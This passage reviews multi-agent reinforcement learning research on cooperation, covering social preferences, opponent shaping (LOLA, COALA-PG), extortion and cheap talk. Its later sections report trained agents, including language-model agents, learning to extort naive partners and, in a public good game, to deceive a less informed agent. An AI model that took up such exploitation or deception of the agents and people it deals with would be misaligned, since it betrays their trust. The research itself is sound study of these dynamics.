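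A benevolent agent wants the others to do well on average, even if it does badly itself. If its cleaning brings the others many apples, it has good reason to clean constantly and eat nothing. True rewards help it find this division of labour, which is productive but very unequal. SRA's rescaling step may discourage this division. An agent that rarely eats has little variation in its own results, so rescaling makes each of its apples count for more. An apple then counts most when it goes to the agent with the fewest, as in Nash welfare. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it.

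Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards are the obstacle for inequity aversion because they record what an agent has earned so far, which is a poor guide to how well off it is. An agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning. If the penalty for being ahead is strong, the agent that is ahead stops eating. Groups with true rewards and a strong penalty harvested nothing on any tuning seed, so the tuning settled on a weak penalty that did little to share the work. With the look-ahead, SRR credits the cleaner with the apples it can expect, which makes a stronger penalty workable. Adding the look-ahead doubled the SRR group's harvest.

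This comparison changes two things at once, because the true-reward learner had no look-ahead. A cleaner test would give it one under the full view. In groups of seven, however, SRR agents did better than agents with true rewards even without the look-ahead. They harvested 1,069 and their poorest agent got 116, against 345 and 11 with true rewards. Adding the look-ahead did not improve the SRR agents' results. The source of the rewards may not explain the gap either, because the two learners used different penalty weights.

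### Partial views, larger groups and different values

The look-ahead becomes harmful when agents see only part of the map. Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to 15 by 15 cells, retuned every learner and trained for 7 million steps instead of 5 million. In Clean Up, benevolent SRA agents still harvested about 1,280 apples without memory and 1,725 with it. Inequity-averse SRR agents harvested none without memory and about 400 with it.

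The memoryless SRR agents' reward estimates still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, so estimation error doesn't explain their low harvest. Removing the look-ahead raised their harvest slightly, to 111 apples. Agents with true rewards harvested 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it. Under a partial view, the critic has to value a position from a view of part of the map that its own agent may never have seen from there. The resulting errors make an inequity-averse agent react to inequality that doesn't exist. In SRA, the same errors only add noise to the credit for each action.

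Group size changes the ranking of the learners. These are the Clean Up results, with the collective return first and the poorest agent's return second:

| Agents | True rewards, benevolent | SRA, benevolent | True rewards, inequity-averse | SRR with look-ahead, inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010; 0 | 768; 173 | 820; 216 | 664; 160 |
| 5 | 1,530; 0 | 1,286; 83 | 964; 96 | 1,353; 252 |
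| 7 | 2,609; 0 | 1,953; 34 | 345; 11 | 1,006; 100 |

With three agents, inequity aversion works at least as well with true rewards as with estimates, and estimates have an advantage only in larger groups. In Escape Room, inequity-averse SRR agents reach the optimum in groups of three to twelve, while benevolent SRA agents earn 31 out of a possible 45 with ten agents and nothing with twelve. Mohamed and colleagues attribute SRA's decline to its averaging over the other agents, which makes each one matter less as the group grows. Averaging can't fully explain the decline, because benevolent agents with true rewards also average over the others and earn the full 45. In Commons Harvest with nine agents, almost every learner with a social preference ended up in beam fights with a large negative return, whether it used true rewards or estimates.

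Mohamed and colleagues also tested projection between agents with different values. They gave two of the five Clean Up agents 2 per apple instead of 1, with all other settings unchanged. The poorest agents were still better off in the self-referenced groups than in the true-reward groups, with 101 against 1 under benevolence and 224 against 117 under inequity aversion. But this was a weak test of whether wrongly assuming shared values does harm, because the agents with true rewards could tell that some apples were worth more and didn't act on it. In every group, the two agents ate about as many apples as the rest and earned about twice the return.

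In other experiments, agents did act on such a difference, with bad results. *Fairness over Equality* describes a harvest game for ten Q-learners in which five get 0.5 per apple and five get 1.5. Inequity-averse agents with the lower reward inevitably fell behind, and the penalty for this was so high that they stopped moving. Under social value orientation, the lower-reward agents aimed their beams at the higher-reward agents, because removing a rival from the game narrows the gap.

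The proposed remedy is to measure each agent against its own record:

$$\hat{e}_i=\frac{e_i-e_i^{min}}{e_i^{max}-e_i^{min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest running scores the agent has had so far. An agent reads these relative scores from the others it can see, who also pass on what they last knew about agents out of view. With this change and a few others, the agents stopped singling out the better-paid ones, and both groups harvested more sustainably. Self-reference has a similar effect without any correction. An agent that applies its own reward model to everyone values all apples alike, so two agents who eat the same amount look equally well off to it, and it has no gap to close.

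## Modelling others while staying self-interested

The self-referenced agents estimate what others gain and also care about it. A selfish agent could also model its partner, but only to predict what the partner will do and choose the action that earns it the most reward. In some experiments such agents do not cooperate at all, while in others purely selfish agents learn to cooperate because they model each other. The outcome depends on whether an agent can foresee how its partner will respond to its own moves.

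### A predictor with and without concern

The agents of Albarracin and colleagues predict their partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a particle filter. This is a large set of guesses about something hidden, each with a weight that grows when the guess explains events well. Each guess, or particle, describes the partner with four numbers: a general bias towards cooperating α, a tendency to return the last move ρ, a precision β, and the partner's own concern weight λⱼ. According to a given particle, the partner cooperates with probability

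$$P(\text{cooperate})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+\rho f+5\lambda_j-1-p)}}$$

Here *f* is 1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected, and *p* is the partner's estimate of how often the agent cooperates. The terms 5λⱼ − 1 − *p* come from the earlier threshold calculation and are the advantage of cooperating.

Suppose there are only two particles, with equal weights. In both, the partner is selfish, β is 1 and *p* is 0.5. One describes a reciprocator (α = 1.5, ρ = 2), which cooperates with probability 0.88 after the agent cooperates and 0.12 after it defects. The other describes a steady defector (α = −0.5, ρ = 0), which cooperates with probability 0.12 whatever the agent does. If the agent cooperates and the partner also cooperates, the reciprocator's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the agent defects, both particles predict the same reply, so the partner's response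 leaves their weights at 0.5. An agent that always defects would therefore never find out that its partner was willing to reciprocate.

The agent averages the particles' predictions, but relies on a simpler fixed rule while they disagree. It then works out the expected payoffs for both players and usually picks the action with the higher weighted value. Only its beliefs about the partner change with experience. The researchers set λ in advance, and the agent doesn't learn a policy by reinforcement.

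The main comparison used 25 runs of 100 rounds for each pair:

| Both agents | Rounds in which both cooperate | Rounds in which both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, no particle filter | 0% | 100% |
| Selfish, with particle filter | 0% | 96% |
| λ = 0.6, with particle filter | 95% | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in concern, so the particle filter can't be what produces the cooperation. But the zero in the second row was almost guaranteed, because these agents planned one round at a time, and a forecast doesn't help a selfish player who plans that way. The comparison therefore couldn't have shown any benefit from foreseeing a partner's reply.

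Inference helped a little when the agent already cared about its partner. With a partner at λ = 0.7, it raised mutual cooperation from 1.8% to 2.2% for an agent with a weight of 0.2, from 11.7% to 13.7% at 0.3, and from 46.9% to 52.8% at 0.4, which is close to the threshold. From 0.5 upwards it made almost no difference. The gain was larger when both agents had the same moderate weight, as in the earlier two-by-two table. The exact position of the threshold is less certain, because another set of runs in the same paper, apparently with the same partner and no inference, already had 73% mutual cooperation at a weight of 0.25.

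An agent with λ = 0.6 earned 4.99 less per round than the selfish agent it played against, almost the largest gap the game allows. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating and earned zero. Because λ is fixed, the agent cannot stop cooperating in response to what it learns about a partner.

Forecasts help a selfish agent more in games where its best move depends on the other's plans, though they don't necessarily lead to cooperation. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, had two agents compete for food on a small map with limited vision. One agent was a deep Q-learner with an extra network that predicted where its rival was heading. Training never collapsed with this network, whereas the plain learner had failed runs in three of the four settings that used one-step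 updates. The advantage carried over to a new rival that also went after food, but disappeared against a rival that followed the learner and on a map with plenty of food.

The researchers also blanked out the predictions after training. On the map with plenty of food, the benefit remained, so the predictions had mainly helped there by making training more stable. The foraging game can't test cooperation, because any food one agent gets is lost to the other, so it would be useful to repeat this check in a social dilemma.

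### Looking more than one round ahead

Albarracin and colleagues also let agents compare whole sequences of moves, predicting how the partner would reply to each. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it planned one round ahead and in 95% when it planned two. Its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. The threshold formula implies roughly the one-round figure, because at this weight the agent prefers to cooperate only if it expects its partner to cooperate less than half the time, and tit-for-tat cooperates exactly as often as the agent does.

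That agent still cared somewhat about its partner, but a purely selfish agent with an accurate forecast should behave in the same way. These are its own payoffs from each two-round plan:

| Plan | Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | Tit-for-tat is about to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
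| Defect, defect | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

In both cases the best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the next round. But the agent makes a new plan every round, so it always cooperates.

Planning had the opposite effect when the partner was an agent of the same kind that planned one round ahead. At λ = 0.4, a three-round horizon lowered mutual cooperation from 53% to 46%. These partners hardly responded to the planner's last move, so the planner gained almost nothing in later rounds by cooperating. More foresight gives a selfish motive more influence on an agent's choices, and whether that leads to cooperation depends on the partner.

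### Influencing how the other learns

Tit-for-tat responds to its partner by following a fixed rule. A learner also responds, but more slowly, as experience changes its policy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method for designing agents that take their partner's learning into account.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected returns. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that most increases *V*₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive step of its own, and maximises *V*₁ as it will be after that step. This adds a second term to the update:

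$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_{1}V_1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{1}\nabla_{2}V_2$$

∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. The new term multiplies how much the agent gains from a change in its partner's policy by how much the agent can alter the direction of that change. The partner's return *V*₂ appears only because it determines what the partner will learn, and the agent gives it no weight as a goal.

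A simplified prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how this can lead to reciprocity. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *a* after its partner has cooperated, and always defects after a defection. The partner has no memory and cooperates with probability *y*. Their average payoffs per round are

$$V_1=1+4y-ay(1+y),\qquad V_2=1-y+4ay-ay^2$$

If *a* starts at 0 and *y* at 0.5, raising *a* lowers *V*₁ at a rate of 0.75, so a naive agent keeps defecting. The partner's return changes with *y* at a rate of 3*a* − 1, so a naive partner learns to defect when *a* is below one third and to cooperate when *a* is above it.

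The LOLA agent takes this into account. Its own return rises by 4 for each unit of *y*, and each unit of *a* adds 3 to the partner's rate of change. The second term is therefore 4 × 3 × η = 12η, which outweighs the loss of 0.75 when η is above 0.0625. The agent then becomes more likely to return cooperation, purely for its own benefit.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. With exact gradients, 81% of pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of unexpected results in AI research, report that this surprised the researchers. A separate comparison gave these average returns:

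| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner earns | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent earns | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A designer who cares only about their own agent's reward does better with LOLA in both columns. This is the reverse of the designers' earlier choice between a selfish agent and a concerned one.

The result was weaker in the Coin Game. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read their partner's parameters, and about 60% were when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

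LOLA also has a logical flaw, because each agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false whenever the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

### Extortion

Once an agent can steer a partner's learning, it has no particular reason to steer it towards a fair outcome. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that make cooperation the partner's best reply and still keep most of the gain. One such rule for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is:

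| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 27% |
| Both defected | 0% |

If the partner always defects, both players soon end up with 1 per round. If the partner always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. In the long run, the extortioner's gain over 1 is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does. A selfish partner that adapts to this rule therefore learns to cooperate, even though most of the gain goes to the extortioner.

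Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that extortion is also a step towards cooperation. Their method, COALA-PG, treats a long series of episodes as a single episode. A naive partner updates its policy after each episode, while the learning-aware agent keeps its policy fixed until the series ends. The agent's network receives the history of the whole series. Because the agent maximises total reward over the series, it takes into account how its early moves affect the partner's later behaviour. It doesn't need to know the partner's parameters or learning rule.

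One complication is that naive learners usually update from a batch of *B* games played in parallel. A single move has only a small influence on the update, but the update then affects every game in the batch. COALA-PG gives an action in game *b* the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(\text{reward in the rest of this episode of game } b+\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\text{reward in later episodes of game } b'\Big)$$

Suppose there are 100 games, and a cooperative move lowers the agent's reward by 2 now but shifts the partner's policy enough to raise the agent's later reward by 0.05 in each game. The credit for the move is (−2 + 100 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.03, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If it counted only the game in which it made the move, the total would be −1.95 and it would learn to defect. In experiments, agents learned to defect both with an older method that gave too much weight to the current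 episode and with a version of the new method that ignored the other games.

With exact gradients in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depended on which agents were in the group. A learning-aware agent facing naive learners learned to extort them, even if it started out always defecting. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents from the start also came to cooperate. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none of them updated during a series, so they couldn't observe how their moves affected each other's learning.

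This also explains why LOLA works, and when it fails. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. After one or a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the partner, so the agent has an incentive both to shape a learner and to cooperate with another shaper. After 20 steps, the learner no longer resembles the partner, so each agent tries to extort the other and both do badly. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by freezing a policy trained with many simulated steps and pairing it with a new naive learner, which the policy extorted.

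In CleanUp-Lite, learning-aware agents got naive partners to clean more and zap less. The naive partners did more than their share of the cleaning, yet they earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the older methods. When learning-aware agents from mixed groups met each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained with the older methods. These results come from five seeds.

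### Adapting within a single game

COALA-PG still needs a group with two kinds of learner, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes that division. Its agents have a network that reads the whole game so far, so they can change their behaviour during a game without changing the network's weights. This in-context learning replaces the naive learner's updates.

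The game is a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each learner plays half its games against another learner and half against simple players, whose probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round are drawn at random. The learner is not told which kind of partner it has. Under these conditions, selfish learners came to cooperate with each other with both training methods tested, a standard method and one that uses a network to predict how the game will continue and picks actions by simulating the next 15 rounds.

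To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple players. It learned to work out from the first rounds what kind of player it was facing and to switch to the best response during the game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
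3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and their weight updates then made this behaviour permanent.

Mixed training produces all these effects at once. The simple players keep the learners adaptable, so the learners can extort one another, and this mutual extortion leads to cooperation.

Two changes to the training each brought back mutual defection. In one, the researchers removed the simple players, so learners no longer had a reason to adapt during a game. In the other, they told each learner at the start whether its partner was another learner or a simple player and, for a simple player, the exact probabilities it used. The learner could then choose its best response without inferring anything from its partner's moves, so its partner could not use those moves to influence it. As with the Q-learners of Barfuss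 and Meylahn, better information made selfish agents less cooperative.

The evidence for the individual steps is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. With the standard training method, some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. For the predictive method, removing the simple players also meant replacing the games the network first trained on, so that comparison changes two things at once. All the experiments use one game and small networks.

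### Language models trained against each other

Language models learn some cooperative habits in their earlier training, but ordinary reinforcement learning can remove them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own reward in three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the moves. All the models ended up playing greedily.

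The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, a method that has the same aim as LOLA but is cheap enough for large models. Write *A*₁ for the amount by which an agent's results beat expectations after an action, and *A*₂ for the same quantity for its partner. The agent's action at time *t* gets the credit

$$A_{1,t}+\beta\gamma\,A_{2,t}\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_{1,k}$$

The sum measures how well the agent has been doing lately. Suppose it is 2, βγ is 1, and an action lowers the agent's reward by 1 but raises the partner's by 3. The credit is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so the agent learns to help. If the sum is −2, the credit is −7 and the agent learns to withhold help. This resembles concern for the partner that turns into spite when the agent does badly. But the formula comes from a selfish objective and the assumption that partners tend to choose what is most valuable to them.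 Under that assumption, a partner that benefits from treating the agent well will do so again.

In the prisoner's dilemma the average reward was 2.96 with the extra term and 1.0 without it, which is the level of constant defection. The most demanding game was Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them. The table compares agents trained in three ways, with "joint-reward" meaning that each agent's objective was the sum of both rewards:

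| Pair | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint-reward, joint-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint-reward, selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, joint-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on a joint reward, which counts their partner's reward as well as their own, do best when paired with each other. Advantage Alignment agents earn somewhat less together, but they lose little to a selfish partner and take some advantage of an unconditionally generous one. When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new selfish model against it, the new model learned to cooperate. A new model trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, learned to exploit the larger model.

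The method isn't fully reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed. Training also uses the partner's advantages, so it requires access to others' rewards, as training a true-reward learner does, although the finished agent plays without them.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got a less friendly result from a method closer to COALA-PG. They used two copies of Gemma-2-2b. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such episodes and saw a running count of all past outcomes. These were the average rewards per round after training:

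| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken (snowdrift) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself. The partner ended up earning far less than the 1 per round it could have earned by always defecting, so it did worse than a Press–Dyson extortioner's victim would. Yet the pair's total roughly doubled, from 2 to 4.06.

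In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led the pair to mutual cooperation only when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, no such change was needed, because a selfish shaper already does best when both players hunt the stag.

### When a forecast makes cooperation pay

The same cost-benefit calculation accounts for both the failures and the successes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating now costs a selfish agent 1 + *p*, where *p* is the chance that its partner cooperates in this round. Suppose that cooperating also raises the chance of the partner cooperating in the next round by Δ*q*. If the agent defects in that round, the increase is worth 4Δ*q* to it. Over two rounds, with discount factor γ, cooperation pays if

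$$\gamma\,\Delta q>\frac{1+p}{4}$$

Even without discounting, Δ*q* has to be above 0.25 against a likely defector and above 0.5 against a likely cooperator. Albarracin and colleagues found that after 60 rounds, their agents' predictions gave a Δ*q* of about 0.99 for tit-for-tat and at most 0.08 for the other fixed partners they tried. For two selfish agents that plan a single round ahead, Δ*q* is zero because each defects whatever the other has done, and better prediction would only make them more certain of this.

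Learners rarely respond to a move as sharply as tit-for-tat does, but their response can last. A move that slightly shifts a partner's policy may increase the agent's reward over many later rounds, and in every game the partner plays in parallel. An agent can therefore benefit from cooperating with a slow learner if its objective covers enough of the future to include this shift. LOLA's objective includes the effect of the partner's next update, and COALA-PG's includes the reward from later episodes.

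Prediction therefore helps a selfish agent cooperate when its own moves change what the other will do later and it can foresee that change. Either condition can fail however accurate the forecast is. The one-round planners ignored the future, and the agents of Weis and colleagues stopped influencing each other once they knew their partners' identities. Even when both conditions hold, the agent will try to bring about whichever response gives it the most reward. This has often led to mutual cooperation with another agent that can also apply pressure, but usually to exploitation of a naive learner in a prisoner's dilemma.

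## Letting agents tell each other what they want

If an agent states its goals and its partner believes it, the partner might not have to infer them. In most experiments the agents can use only cheap talk, so nothing stops them from lying. The value of a message then depends on whether the sender would have sent it even if it were false.

### When a promise carries no information

A message should change a listener's belief only if some senders are more likely than others to send it. Suppose a listener thinks its partner is as likely to cooperate as to defect. If every cooperator promises to cooperate and only 20% of defectors do, the promise raises the probability of cooperation from 0.50 to 0.83. If every defector makes the promise too, the probability stays at 0.50.

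In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every selfish defector promises to cooperate, since it gains if the listener cooperates. A selfish listener would defect even if it believed the promise.

The monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example at the other extreme. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely, and a receiver has to pick the matching action. Both get 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the sender has no reason to mislead. They average 0.5 without messages, but can get 1 every time if the sender can send one of two symbols.

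Even these two agents can fail to communicate. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender gains nothing by making them informative, and if the messages are random, the receiver is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Learners that end up with an unused channel may therefore have reached a stable outcome, which a bigger channel won't change. The choice of symbols is also arbitrary, so two pairs trained separately may learn opposite codes and fail in cross-play.

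The stag hunt lies in between. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a sender that promises to hunt the stag and is believed will want to keep its promise, because it then gets 4 instead of 3. But a sender that plans to hunt a hare also wants the listener to hunt the stag, because it then gets 3 instead of 1, so a cautious listener has some reason to doubt the promise.

### How much partly opposed agents can say

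In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a sender can credibly say when its interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. The sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver picks a number and wants it as close as possible to θ, while the sender wants it as close as possible to θ + *b*.

Let *b* be 0.1. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender that saw 0.5 would report 0.6, so the receiver can't trust exact reports, but it can trust a vaguer one. Suppose the sender only reveals whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the receiver answers with the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 would like the answer to be 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees less than 0.3 prefers 0.15, and one that sees more prefers 0.65, so the sender never gains by lying.

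The largest number of different messages *N* that can carry information in this way is the largest whole number for which

$$2bN(N-1)<1$$

This allows three messages at *b* = 0.05, two at 0.1, and only one at 0.25 or more, where the message carries no information ("babbling"). Garrido-Merchán concludes that agents with conflicting rewards will learn a coarse code no matter how wide their channel is.

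Concern for the receiver reduces the conflict. A sender with concern weight λ wants the receiver to pick θ + (1 − λ)*b*. At *b* = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, the numbers the two want differ by 0.125, which is small enough for two messages. If the receiver also has λ = 0.5, both want the same number and the sender can report θ exactly. Concern should therefore make communication more useful, which experiments can test.

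Messages can also help agents coordinate when neither has anything to reveal. Garrido-Merchán calculates how much they can gain in a snowdrift game, here with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0:

| Arrangement | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| One agent yields and the other doesn't | 9 |
| Each agent yields at random, two thirds of the time | 9.33 |
| A mediator gives each agent private advice | 10.5 |
| Both agents always yield | 12 |

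Half the time, the mediator advises both agents to yield, and otherwise it advises only one to yield. An agent advised to yield knows there is a two-thirds probability that its partner got the same advice. It then earns 4.67 on average whether or not it yields, so it has no reason to disobey.

Garrido-Merchán attributes this gain to a shared random seed, but the advice has to be private. If both agents saw the same draw, neither would yield when it knew the other was about to yield, and the total couldn't exceed 9.33. No advice can sustain the total of 12 unless the rewards change. Advice has no effect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

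### Bargaining over hidden preferences

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether learners would tell each other what they valued. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent privately values each type of item at 0 to 10 per unit. They take turns, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies randomly between 4 and 10 turns, because an agent that knew which turn was last could wait and then make a lopsided offer.

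The researchers gave the agents two channels. One shows the partner the actual proposal, which binds the sender if the partner accepts. The other carries strings of symbols that have no meaning at first and bind nobody. Selfish agents learned from their own rewards, and prosocial agents from the sum of both rewards, which is equivalent to λ = 0.5. The table gives the pair's total reward as a share of the maximum, averaged over 20 seeds:

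| | No messages | Free messages only | Binding proposals and free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish pairs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial pairs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents bargained well once they could see each other's proposals. In one game, they divided five peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, worth 8, 7 and 1 each to agent A and 8, 3 and 2 to agent B. B first asked for four peppers and two cherries, which would have given B 38 and A 30. It later asked for one cherry fewer, which gave B 35 and A 37. This raised their combined value from 68 to 72, out of a possible 77.

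With free messages alone, selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other took everything. Their score of 0.75 doesn't reflect this because it doesn't measure how the reward is divided. This was a harsh test, since an agent had to accept or reject a proposal it couldn't see, and the proposer could take the whole pool unnoticed. In a fairer comparison, where proposals were visible, adding free messages also made no apparent difference. The middle half of the selfish pairs' scores ran from 0.81 to 0.95 with or without them.

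Prosocial agents did learn to use the free channel. In one game, a strawberry was worth 9 to agent A and 10 to agent B. A's hidden proposal at first included the strawberry, but after B's message A left it to B, which gave the pair the highest possible total. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to infer the agents' private values from their messages. It identified 81% of the second agent's values, against 20% by chance, but only 26% of the first agent's. The second agent had learned to report its values, and the first to work out the best division. In selfish pairs, the figures were 25% and 21%.

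The gain from communicating was small, from 0.95 to 0.99, because prosocial agents already did well without it. Most of the improvement over selfish pairs therefore came from prosocial agents valuing their partner's reward. Agents also had trouble developing a shared code. When one prosocial agent trained with a community of ten partners, half of them prosocial, a useful language appeared in only one of the settings, and different partners used the symbols in largely unrelated ways.

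### Announcing a move instead of a motive

Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, studied games in which each payoff has two parts, such as speed and emissions for a delivery company. Both players receive the same pair of numbers but value it differently. The first player adds the squares of the two numbers, so it prefers extremes, while the second multiplies the two numbers together, so it prefers balance. A payoff of (4, 1) is worth 17 to the first player and 4 to the second, while (3, 2) is worth 13 to the first and 6 to the second.

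The players take turns leading. In one version, the leader announces its next move and then has to make it, so the announcement isn't cheap talk. In another, the leader announces the probabilities with which it will choose each move. The leader doesn't state what it values in either version.

In the cooperative version, each agent had to use the same policy whether it was leading or following. In games with a stable outcome, announcements made learning moderately faster but mostly led to the same results as silence. Part of the extra speed may have come from the method itself, because the follower made an additional learning update after each announcement and both agents could observe and remember each other's moves, which the silent learners didn't do.

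In the self-interested version, agents could use different policies for leading and following, and the outcome did change. In the game with the payoffs above, each leader learned to announce its own favourite outcome and the follower went along, so the pair alternated between their favourites and shared the advantage over time. But announcements could also do harm. In a larger game, the agents settled more often on an outcome worth 11.25 and 4.5, although another stable outcome was worth 13 and 6. In games with no stable outcome, they no longer settled mainly on a compromise, because the follower could exploit whatever the leader announced.

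### Talking about an uncertain public good

In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023), agents could send messages about the game itself. The game is Banchio and Mantegazza's common pool with four coins per player, except that the factor *f* that multiplies the pool before the players split it can also be below 1 or above 2. Investing changes a player's own payoff by 2*f* − 4 coins, whatever its partner does. Of the values tested, only *f* = 1.5 makes the game a dilemma, because a player loses 1 coin by investing, but both end up with 6 if both invest and 4 if neither does.

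The agents learned independently on four values of *f* at once, and some saw *f* only with random error. The researchers also changed the training to favour messages that depended on what the sender saw and actions that depended on the messages received. The table shows how often agents invested, first without messages and then with them:

| *f* | Best selfish choice | Both informed | Both uncertain | One informed: informed agent | One informed: uncertain agent |
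|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | keep | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.95 |
| 1.5 | keep | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.16 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 0.36 → 0.96 |
| 2.5 | invest | 1.00 → 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.89 | 0.61 → 0.97 |
| 3.5 | invest | 1.00 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.97 |

The strongest evidence that communication helps comes from the pair in which both agents were uncertain. These agents also kept a statistical model of the values of *f* they had seen. Messages raised their investment from 16% to 65% in the dilemma and from 76% to 92% in the game with *f* = 2.5.

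When only one agent knew *f*, it learned to deceive the other. The uncertain agent invested at least 95% of the time in every game, including those where investing cost it coins. Its average gain over never investing, across the four games, fell from about 0.5 coins without messages to almost nothing with them. Giving this agent a statistical model of *f* protected it somewhat, reducing how often it invested in the dilemma with messages from 96% to 64%.

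Garrido-Merchán uses a courtroom example to explain how a listener can reasonably follow misleading messages. A judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor commits in advance to an investigation that accuses every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Exactly half of the accused are then guilty, so the judge convicts them all. That is 60% of defendants, twice as many as with a fully accurate investigation. The uncertain investor was in a similar position, because the researchers chose values of *f* for which always investing and never investing bring the same number of coins on average.

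The increase from 2% to 32% among fully informed agents is weaker evidence that talking helps. These agents had nothing to tell each other about *f*, and with messages they also invested less often in the games where investing was best. The training that made them react to messages may simply have made their choices less exact. With three informed players, investment in such games fell further. At *f* = 3.5, messages cut it from 95% to 33%, although investing was in everyone's interest. Three uncertain players with the statistical model invested 73% of the time at *f* = 0.5, where a higher cooperation rate is not a success because every investment destroys half the coins.

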